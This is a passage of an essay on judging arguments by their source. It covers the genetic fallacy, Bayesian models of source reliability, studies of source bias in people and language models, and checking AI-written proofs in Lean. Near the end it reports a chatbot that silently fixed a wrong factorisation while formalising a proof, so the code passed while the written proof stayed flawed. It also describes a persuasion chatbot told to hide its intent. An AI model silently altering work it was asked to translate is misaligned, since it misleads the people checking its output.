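He says the fallacy is to present an accusation about origins as if it settled the matter when other justifications exist. This fits the earlier definition, because an origin can be irrelevant to the truth in more than one way. The politician's electoral motive was never relevant. Kekulé's dream may have deserved a little credence as a chemist's hunch, but it adds no evidence once we have the experimental results.

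People also find it hard to remove a source's influence after they stop trusting the source. An ideal reasoner would subtract whatever support the source had provided. But people tend to find support everywhere for an idea they have accepted, so a belief may seem to rest on independent observations that they noticed only because of the original source. Yudkowsky's main example is people who no longer think that God wrote the Bible but still consider it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. One commenter described a close friend who turned out to be something of a compulsive liar. The commenter remembered some of the friend's claims as plain facts, without remembering who had made them.

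Yudkowsky recommends re-examining everything that came from a discredited source, and being extremely suspicious if it all turns out to be right. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a source supplied ten unrelated beliefs without regard to their truth, in a field where 30% of such claims are true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. A reader who checks the ten beliefs and accepts them all should suspect that she was too lenient, especially if she also learned her standards from the source. She has less reason for suspicion if she had already discarded the source's worst claims. Rejecting all ten would also be a mistake (Yudkowsky's slogan is "reversed stupidity is not intelligence"), since about three are probably true.

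### A dream, a forgery and a drug trial

A theorem might come to a mathematician in a dream. Until someone proves it, its credibility depends partly on the dreamer, because a person who has worked on a problem for years may have hunches that are better than chance. Once competent readers have checked a proof, the dream no longer matters. Boudry makes this point about the theorem that there is no largest prime. Someone might have learned it while drunk or wanted to believe it because of a bet, but the proof takes only a moment. If we multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list.

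How a proof was checked can still matter when the proof is long. Klement describes finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and reassuring himself that he is usually right about such things. If he then remembers that he was working under great stress or pressure to publish, his track record gives him less reason for confidence.

A rumour traced to a forger is different, because the forged document may be the only evidence. Suppose a town believes its mayor took a bribe, and an investigator shows that the only evidence, a letter, is a forgery. Twenty people may have repeated the story, but they all relied on the letter. The townspeople should now be only as confident that he took a bribe as they were before the letter appeared, which does not mean they should declare him honest. The forgery might count slightly in his favour if his enemies resorted to it after a long search for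 real evidence, or slightly against him if forgers pick targets whom people already have reason to suspect. If bank records also showed a payment from a builder, the forgery would not make those records weaker evidence.

A drug claim traced to its manufacturer falls between these cases. The company's trial is more informative than a coin toss, because a useless drug is more likely to fail it than a good one. With the earlier starting credence of 0.30, suppose that company trials give favourable results for 90% of drugs that work and 45% of those that don't (these figures are again invented). A favourable result is then twice as likely if the drug works, and it raises the reader's credence to 0.46, compared with 0.77 for the careful trial. Ward says that industry funding is a reason to examine the researchers' claims and methods more critically, but doesn't entail that their results are wrong.

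A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained how a drug company's researchers could mislead people even while being honest. They might fear that a particular side effect will make their drug fail, and correctly show that the drug doesn't cause it, but miss another danger because they focused mostly on the first. A reader who checks their study will find nothing wrong with it. She should accept its result without concluding that the drug is safe, and an independent study of other side effects would help her more than further discussion of the company's motives.

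### Limits on abuse

Every belief has causes, so anyone who wants to avoid the argument for a belief can discuss the belief's causes instead. C. S. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay. The Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how the opponent came to hold the view. Allowing any reasoning from origins may encourage this habit.

Comments on Yudkowsky's post suggest that the worry is justified. One commenter wanted to heavily discount any argument from a group that would make money by persuading people, whatever the quality of its evidence. Another accepted only claims that could be traced back to settled physics, and thought that "systematic and flagrant abuse" of the fallacy was probably the quickest way to truth. Rules like these may help someone decide what to read first, but anyone who uses them to judge what is true will reject good evidence along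 with bad.

Forbidding all reasoning from origins would be worse, because it would protect the forger. A better safeguard is to require proof from anyone who uses a belief's origin to discredit it. First, their account of the origin must be credible. Freud traced belief in God to collective guilt over the prehistoric murder of a father by his sons. Boudry says that this account would damage religious belief if it were true, but that few scientists today would take it seriously. Second, they must show that the process would have produced the belief about as often if the belief were false. Finding a motive doesn't show this, because people with a motive to say something may still prefer to say it when it is true.

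Even a successful accusation about a belief's origins doesn't justify lowering confidence below what the remaining evidence supports, unless the process that produced the belief tends towards error. Accusers also have to apply the same test to their own beliefs, which have causes too. Yudkowsky adds that people should be suspicious of accusations about the origins of beliefs they already dislike, and that technical arguments, where they exist, should take priority over the psychology of the people making them. These standards make bad faith easier to recognise, though they won't restrain someone who argues that way. To meet them, the tobacco industry would have had to show that medical researchers would have linked smoking to cancer even if smoking were harmless, and Hitler's dislike of cigarettes was no evidence of that.

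## How source and content combine

The woman with the herbal remedy could not tell whether her friend had relied on a careful trial or a coin toss. Most people who hear a report are similarly unsure of both the claim and the person making it. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out how these two uncertainties affect each other in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Hahn, Harris and Corner applied a simple version of their model to everyday arguments in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009).

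### A report from an uncertain source

The model has three parts: the claim in question, the source's reliability and the source's report of some evidence.

Hypothesis → Report ← Reliability

The report depends on the facts and also on whether the source passes them on faithfully. Before anyone hears the report, the hypothesis and the source's reliability are independent of each other. To find how probable the report is if the hypothesis is true, the reader averages over the two kinds of source she might be dealing with:

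P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

She does the same for the case where the hypothesis is false. Dividing the first result by the second gives an ordinary likelihood ratio, so she needs no special rule for her doubts about the source.

In an example with invented figures, a laboratory test on a steel sample comes out positive for 90% of unsafe bridges and 10% of sound ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. A reliable source reports the real result. An unreliable source says "positive" half the time, whatever the test showed. The reader hears from a source that the test was positive and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable.

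If the bridge is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74

If the bridge is sound: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.26

The ratio has dropped from 9 to about 2.8. If her credence that the bridge is unsafe started at 0.5, it should now be 0.74, compared with 0.90 if she had seen the result herself. The next table repeats the calculation for a perfect test and for a weaker one that is positive for 60% of unsafe bridges and 40% of sound ones.

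| Chance that the source is reliable | Credence after a weak test | After a good test | After a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The effect of a more trustworthy source depends on what it reports, so source and content don't simply add up. In the table, replacing a source that is 30% likely to be reliable with one that is 90% likely adds 6 percentage points for the weak test, 24 for the good one and 30 for the perfect one. Each rise above 0.5 is the rise a fully reliable source would have produced, multiplied by the chance that this source is reliable. The exact product depends on the even starting point and symmetrical figures I've chosen, but source and content interact in the same general way with other numbers.

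The last column also shows that one report from a source that is 60% likely to be reliable can't raise the reader's confidence above 0.80, however strong the evidence it describes. Hahn and colleagues plot a similar case in which the message itself has a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion, and the curve still levels off. A reader near this limit gains little from hearing the same source describe even stronger evidence, and would do better to find out whether the source is reliable.

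### Two experiments on everyday arguments

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way by giving short dialogues to 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a new drug is safe because experiments have found no side effects. Depending on the version, there were fifty experiments or only one, and Dave read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from a dubious address. Other dialogues concerned a genetically modified crop, a games console and a dress in a shop. Each student judged all four combinations of source and evidence, each on a different topic, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be.

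The students gave higher ratings when the source was better and when the evidence was stronger, and the two together raised ratings more than their separate effects would predict. This interaction was statistically clear but small. Its F value, which compares the variation due to a factor with the unexplained variation, was 7.9, against 248 for the source and 102 for the evidence. The students had good reason to use the source as evidence, because they couldn't tell from an email that mentions fifty experiments whether anyone had carried them out.

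In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how far they themselves thought an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after reading one of three messages. The strongest message cited independent tests in which a new ingredient made athletes 6% faster over 200 metres. A weaker one quoted a tennis player and mentioned a football team's enthusiasm, and the weakest praised the drink's bubbles and its name. Half the students read the message as a circular email and half as a report from a consumer watchdog. The source made a statistically significant difference only for the middle message.

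Hahn and colleagues count this as support for the Bayesian account, under which beliefs shift less near the ends of the scale. The test is lenient because the account allows the source to matter either more or less as the message improves, depending on how convinced the reader already is. With only twenty students in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences. The results count against simple addition, but they can't show whether the students gave the source the right weight, because the rating scale was too coarse to estimate their likelihood ratios.

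In many older experiments, people watched someone draw coloured chips from a bag and estimated the mix of colours inside. They changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that this was partly because participants reasonably distrusted their source, the experimenter, who had typically fixed the "random" draws in advance.

### When the report discredits the source

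A report can also change what the reader thinks of its source. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she thinks a stranger is 80% likely to be reliable, and he makes a claim she had thought 10% likely to be true. For simplicity, suppose that reliable strangers assert the claim whenever it is true and never when it is false, while unreliable ones assert it half the time, whether or not it is true. Among 1,000 such strangers, 80 of the 800 reliable ones would assert the claim, all correctly, and 100 of the 200 unreliable ones would assert it, 10 of them correctly. Of those 180 assertions, 90 are true and 80 come from reliable people. After hearing the claim, she should therefore think it 50% likely to be true and the stranger about 44% likely to be reliable.

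Her credence in the claim should now rise from 0.1 to 0.5, while her confidence that the stranger is reliable should fall from 0.8 to 0.44. His report depends on both the facts and his reliability, as the total of the two dice depends on both dice, so the facts and his reliability are no longer independent for her once she hears it. If she later confirms the claim by other means, only the 90 true assertions remain possible, and her confidence in him rises to 0.89, above the original 0.8.

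In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people make roughly this inference. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of speakers before and after each speaker made a claim. One speaker, Michael, was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and he named either plenty to drink or valium as one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Across the topics, expected claims raised reliability ratings by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. A replication with 79 people found a similar rise, but its estimated fall of 0.2 was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

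Another experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. In one scenario, participants heard Michael talk about coughs and then rated his claim that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Across the scenarios, participants rated the second claim 0.64 points lower when the first claim was unexpected than when it was expected.

The inference turns dogmatic when someone counts a claim's implausibility twice. The 0.5 in the example already allows for the possibility that the stranger is unreliable. If the reader first lowers her trust in him to 0.44 because his claim is implausible, then uses that figure to assess the same report, her confidence in the claim falls to 0.22. A matching report from a second stranger, independent of the first and initially just as trustworthy, should raise her confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. But if she dismisses each person for disagreeing with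 her, she can never learn from anyone else that she is wrong.

Even without double counting, people who start with different beliefs will come to trust different sources and then weigh later evidence differently. Collins and colleagues think this may contribute to political polarization. Their participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false and had not rated them wholly unconvincing beforehand, so disagreement alone was enough to reduce trust.

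Polarization will go faster if people treat an opponent's word as evidence for the opposite. This can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, where the worst source is no better or worse than a coin toss. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere does allow for sources that are usually wrong. In the two experiments in which Collins and colleagues measured belief in the claims, reliable speakers raised ratings by 1.84 and 2.23 points, while unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72 and 1.73. Appealing to a nurse's expertise is reasonable where there is no other evidence. Rating a claim below its starting point because an addict made it is an *ad hominem* argument, an attack on the speaker, and would be justified only if addicts were more likely to make such claims when they were false than when they were true. The participants may not all have reasoned that badly, however, because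 they were asked how "convincing" the claim was, and some may have rated how well Michael supported it rather than how likely it was to be true.

### From a report to an argument

Collins and colleagues distinguish two reasons for caring about a source. Sometimes the source's endorsement is itself the evidence, as when an authority only says that something is so. At other times the source only transmits evidence, as when a laboratory sends a doctor a test result, and it matters whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. An argument can include both, but it also contains reasoning that readers can follow for themselves. Collins and colleagues accept that the source is not obviously relevant to a deductively valid argument, or to an inductive one whose facts the recipient can check. Their models do not cover such checking, because the person in them only hears a report and decides how far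 to trust it.

Extending the bridge example shows how the source's influence shrinks as inspection improves. Suppose the reader can check the report against the laboratory's records. An accurate report always passes this check, and a false one sometimes does. The table shows her credence that the bridge is unsafe after a report of a positive result on the good test has passed, using the same invented figures as before.

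| Chance that her check exposes a false report | Source 30% likely to be reliable | Source 90% likely to be reliable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.62 | 0.86 | 24 points |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 15 points |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 4 points |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 points |

A check that catches half of all false reports removes well under half of the difference between the two sources. Only a very good check makes the source nearly irrelevant. Even a perfect check covers only this one test result, so the reader may still have reason to care about the source if the source has information that the report leaves out.

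### The same text under another name

A name can affect a reader's verdict in two ways. She may use it as evidence, finishing the argument, remaining unsure about one step and letting the author's record decide. Or she may see the name first and read the doubtful step more generously because of it, which is a bias in her reading. Both shift the verdict in the same way, so an experiment that changes only the name can measure its effect but can't show which of the two occurred. Indirect signs can help distinguish them. If readers are using the name as evidence, it should matter less to those who are better able to check the argument, and less for features they can see for themselves.

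The peer-review experiment by Huber and colleagues bears on both points. Its main comparison used 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations gave no author's name, so the name could not affect who agreed to take part. Besides the 42-point gap in rejection rates, the name made a large difference to favourable recommendations. Among reviewers, 10% recommended acceptance or only minor revision under the novice's name, 24% with no name, and 59% under the Nobel laureate's.

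The laureate's name improved the ratings on all six aspects of the paper that reviewers assessed. One was whether the data supported the conclusions. An author's record may be some evidence of that, since a reviewer can't watch the analysis being done. But another was whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could see for themselves. Huber and colleagues also found no sign that the name affected the recommendations of heavily cited reviewers any less than those of others. Citations are only a rough measure of a reviewer's ability to check this particular paper, but both results suggest that at least part of the effect was bias. The team's explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything connected with it. Nobody had an independent measure of the paper's quality, so we can't tell from this study how much of the effect was unjustified.

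Psychologists have found that a source's influence depends on how much the reader cares about the issue. Collins and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in which the reliability of the source determined how persuasive a message was when the issue had little personal relevance, while the strength of the arguments determined it when the issue mattered to people personally. This looks like sensible use of evidence, since someone who has barely read an argument has little except the source to go on. But people who follow experts out of habit, without considering whether the experts are likely to be right, would produce the same result, so the experiment can't show whether people gave the source an appropriate weight.

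A source can influence readers even when they care about the issue. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran found, again according to Collins and colleagues, that a source's expertise influenced the direction of people's thoughts about a message when the task was important and the message was ambiguous. The study could detect this change in how people read the message because it examined their thoughts as well as their verdicts. It could not show that the change was a mistake. An expert's ambiguous sentence is more likely to have a sound meaning than a novice's, so a generous reading may sometimes be accurate.

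### Language models as readers

Language models now grade essays and screen job applications. They are also convenient subjects for this kind of experiment, because one model can judge the same text under many labels without remembering its earlier answers. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each of the four then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one of which named no source, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

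When no source was given, the models' average agreement with the statements was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6 percentage points. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 in xAI's Grok 2, and less than 5 in the other two models. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people.

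In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. That makes the speaker unusual, but it is no reason to think the statement false, and someone who departs from their government's position may well deserve more attention. If the explanation reflects how the model reached its rating, this was bias. However, a model's account of its reasoning may be inaccurate, and the average drops alone would not show their cause.

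A stronger design compares true and false labels with no labels. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in ninety-nine styles, and GPT-4's version of each. In the study, 556 human participants and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

| Labels shown | Humans choosing the AI passage | Language models choosing the AI passage |
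|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Both groups favoured whichever passage they thought a human had written, and the models did so much more strongly. The label could have been useful evidence if AI passages were generally worse matches, but the choices made without labels don't suggest that they were. The readers also had both passages in full and were asked about the passages themselves, so their preference comes close to showing bias. Queneau's fame does not explain the models' preference, which remained when Haverals and Martin replaced the original labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". They also found that evaluators praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other, which suggests that the label affected how they read the text.

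### Labels and persuasion

Rating a text is different from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Participants may have judged the messages by their content or considered the two kinds of expert equally trustworthy.

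Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels by having 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had been talking with an AI, so the label could hardly have given most of them any new evidence.

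A third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The shift in this group was smaller, at 6.3 points. Participants had good reason to treat the instructions as evidence, since a chatbot following them would argue for the policy whether or not the policy was good. The disclosure may also have changed how participants read the chatbot's messages, because they reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after the change in attitude, so they can't tell which came first.

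The experiment also cannot show whether halving the chatbot's influence was the right correction, because there is no correct attitude to a policy to measure against. A better test would have the chatbot argue for factual claims, some true and some false, with and without the disclosure. If people use the disclosure well, it should reduce belief in the false claims more than in the true ones. If it only makes them hostile to the chatbot, they may reject both about equally.

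## Steps the reader has not verified

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would never need to read a proof. The rules of probability assign 1 to every logical truth, so someone who followed them perfectly would already be certain of every theorem and would see at once everything that follows from what she knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Such a reasoner could learn the length of the crack from the bridge piece, but she would learn nothing new from the calculation that turns the measurements into four and a half years.

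Only a bounded reasoner can learn anything from reasoning alone, because she has limited time, memory and skill and can't see every consequence of what she knows. For example, 8,051 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 40% of numbers of that size that pass those three tests are prime. A reader who has done no further work might reasonably think it 40% likely to be prime. If she then multiplies 83 by 97 at someone's suggestion and gets 8,051, her credence that it is prime falls to 0.

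The standard theory rules out her 40% credence, because it requires a credence of 0 from the start. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), proposed loosening the theory so that a person's credences must respect only the logical facts she knows. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), allowed people to be unsure whether a theory entails an observation, and to treat the discovery that it does as evidence. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, so when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts the drift, only the entailment was new.

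Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, set a standard for such credences by imagining a stock market. Each logical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's credence. Roughly, the prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk could make unlimited profits. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), an algorithm that meets this standard learns to predict patterns among logical claims, often long before it could work out whether they are true. The guarantee assumes plenty of time to think, so a reader can't use it to decide what to believe now. But it shows that a credence in an unproved theorem can be more than a guess, and one pattern a reader can use is how often the author's earlier theorems held up.

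### The chance of a hidden flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a reader faced with a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, by which they mean that its theories and model are adequate and its calculations correct. To find the probability of the catastrophe itself, X, the reader has to allow for both possibilities:

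P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose she thinks the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. She should then put the overall chance of a catastrophe at just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure of having done a calculation correctly, so almost all of the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

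Ord and colleagues cite evidence that flaws are common enough for the formula to matter. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This range is a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates don't carry over directly to other kinds of argument, but they suggest that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is an optimistic estimate for a long argument.

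Rechecking the calculations doesn't catch every flaw. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. A reader who redid his sums would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the physics of the day, which didn't yet include the heat that radioactive decay produces in the Earth.

A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. Before the RHIC, an American particle collider, began operating, its safety report relied on an analysis of about 30 steps, which put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated chance of disaster. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival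 so far as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to consider the question would have that evidence, even in a dangerous universe. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues say that their correction hardly affects moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. This is true when the chance of a flaw is tiny. Many arguments outside physics are looser, so their readers have much more reason to worry about flaws.

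### A chain of twenty steps

Suppose an argument has twenty steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. A careful author gets 1% of steps wrong and a careless one 5%, with errors independent of each other. These rates, like the others in this example, are invented. The probability that at least one step is wrong is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.18, for the careful author and about 0.64 for the careless one.

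The reader now checks the chain. Her check catches 80% of flawed chains and never rejects a sound one. If f is the chance of a flaw before the check and c is the proportion of flawed chains that she catches, then a chain that passes still has this chance of being flawed:

f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

The probability that a chain of reasoning is flawed, given that it passes, is the probability that a chain is flawed and passes divided by the probability that a chain passes. Suppose the reader should have a credence of 0.9 in the conclusion if the chain is sound and 0.1 if it is flawed.

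| Checks passed | Careful author: chance of a flaw | Careful author: credence in conclusion | Careless author: chance of a flaw | Careless author: credence in conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| One | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.85 |

The author's record matters here because it shows how often the author gets a step wrong. Before the reader checks anything, her credence differs by more than 35 percentage points depending on who the author is. After one good check, the difference is still 18 points, so a conscientious reader who has gone through a long argument and found no mistake has a sound reason to ask who wrote it. A second check, by someone who makes different mistakes, reduces the difference to less than 5 points. The same arithmetic applies to any argument in which every step is necessary.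 Whether the argument for AI existential risk has that form is a separate question.

These figures change if the flaws are correlated. One misunderstanding may run through a whole argument, so that its steps tend to fail together. With the same 1% error rate per step, fewer chains would then be flawed, but those would contain more mistakes. The careful author's chain would be flawed only 1% of the time if its twenty steps were always all correct or all wrong, and 20% of the time if no two mistakes ever occurred in the same chain, so 0.18 is close to the worst case. For the careless author, the range is from 0.05 to 1, so 0.64 is much less certain.

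Correlation between checks does more harm. If the checks are perfectly correlated, as with the reader and the expert who always made the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and the credence in the careless author's conclusion stays at 0.69 instead of rising to 0.85. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication for this reason. They also recommend separate arguments for the same conclusion, which can still support it if one fails.

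### Hume's regress

Checking an argument also takes reasoning, and the reader may have reasoned badly. David Hume made this point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof when he first discovers it. His confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows further when his friends approve it, and is greatest when scholars generally accept it. Hume inferred that even demonstration gives us only probability. He argued that we then have to lower our confidence to allow for the chance that our faculties misled us, lower it again for the chance that we misjudged our faculties, and so on without end. He concluded that these corrections would eventually leave us with no confidence at all.

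Someone who starts out 90% confident and multiplies by 0.9 in each later round would be 12% confident after twenty rounds, including the first. Hume didn't think anyone would lose their beliefs this way. He said that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and that the mind can't keep up such strained reflections for long. This may explain why people keep their beliefs despite the argument, but it doesn't show that they should.

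Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic, objected that Hume was using reasoning to prove that reasoning has no force. Hume had anticipated this objection and answered that the sceptic's argument at first borrows its authority from reason, and that both then gradually lose authority together.

His arithmetic is easier to fault. Multiplying by 0.9 each time leaves out the second term of Ord and colleagues' formula, since a conclusion may be true even if the reader's check was faulty. As the argument loses its support, her confidence in the conclusion should approach what it would have been without the argument, which need not be near zero. An endless series of corrections can also have a small total effect. If the first takes away 10% of her confidence, the next 1%, the next 0.1% and so on forever, about 89% of it remains. And an uncertain estimate may be too low as well as too high. A reader who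 thinks the right credence is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95 should settle on 0.9, and she has no reason to lower it each time she remembers that she is unsure.

Ord and colleagues applied one round of the regress to their own paper. They made the very pessimistic assumption that their argument had a 90% chance of being flawed, in which case readers should take a report's figure at face value. In the earlier example, this lowers the revised probability of catastrophe from one in a million to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

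Hume's worry holds only as a practical point about his mathematician, who gains little from checking a proof a tenth time if he has the same blind spot each time.

### Proofs and trust in their authors

If any argument can be judged without regard to its author, a mathematical proof should be. But mathematicians do publish false proofs, and good data on how often are hard to find (Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics even on calculation errors in scientific papers). Some mistakes last for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check more cases than a person could reasonably check by hand.

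Kenny Easwaran argued in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that mathematicians expect a proof to be transferable, meaning that considering the steps should be enough to convince a competent reader, without taking the author's word for anything. The multiplication that settled the case of 8,051 easily meets this requirement.

Some very strong evidence depends on the honesty of the person presenting it. To test whether a large number is prime, mathematicians can pick smaller numbers at random and do a short calculation with each. In the Miller–Rabin test, if an odd number isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks will reveal this, so the chance that it passes with twenty random picks is less than one in a trillion. Few long proofs are that reliable. But a reader who sees the twenty picks in print can't tell whether the author drew them at random or searched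 for twenty that would make a non-prime number pass. Redoing the calculations won't tell her, but she can pick her own numbers at random, an idea that computer scientists have extended in interactive proofs.

An ordinary proof is transferable in principle, but few people who use a long one have checked every step. Most rely on the author, the referees and the fact that nobody has reported an error.

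### What a Lean proof covers

Proof assistants remove much of the reader's need to trust the author. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows. Readers can run the program themselves. Unless it has a bug, the program rejects invalid steps regardless of the author's reputation or motives. An author can still leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an extra axiom, but readers can look for both.

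A reader who doubts one proof checker can use several. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's Lean proof passed three independently built checkers. All three are unlikely to have the same bug. But they all checked the proof against the same formal statement, so they would not detect a mismatch between that statement and Anthropic's claim.

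Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim, which can be harder than it sounds. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. A formula can therefore be true in Lean but false as a mathematician would ordinarily read it. Short and famous statements are the easiest to compare. Earlier in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and published it in Lean. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, reported that the proof was still being assessed but that some members of the Lean community already had full confidence in the result. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) also cited a newspaper report that researchers had verified it. The proof could win such trust so quickly, even though Alpöge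 works for a company that sells AI models, because nobody had to take his word for the steps.

The written proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim about a cubic polynomial with a proof that factorised it wrongly. When they asked the chatbot to put the argument into Lean, it corrected the factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

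Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and released a paper with Lean code. For one lemma, the paper controls the size of a function by using four more derivatives than the result involves, whereas the code needs five, so the code proves something weaker by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

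The code is enough for a reader who only needs to know that the theorem is true. A reader who wants to use the paper's lemma in her own work, or to learn from the paper why the theorem holds, still has to check that part or trust its source. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare an individual paper with its code, as this team did.

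### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In August it had released ten results, each with a formal proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the October results, about 156 of the 372, had a complete Lean proof. It also notes that, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A reader therefore had to trust OpenAI about that match for the 156 results with a Lean proof, and about every step she couldn't check for the rest.

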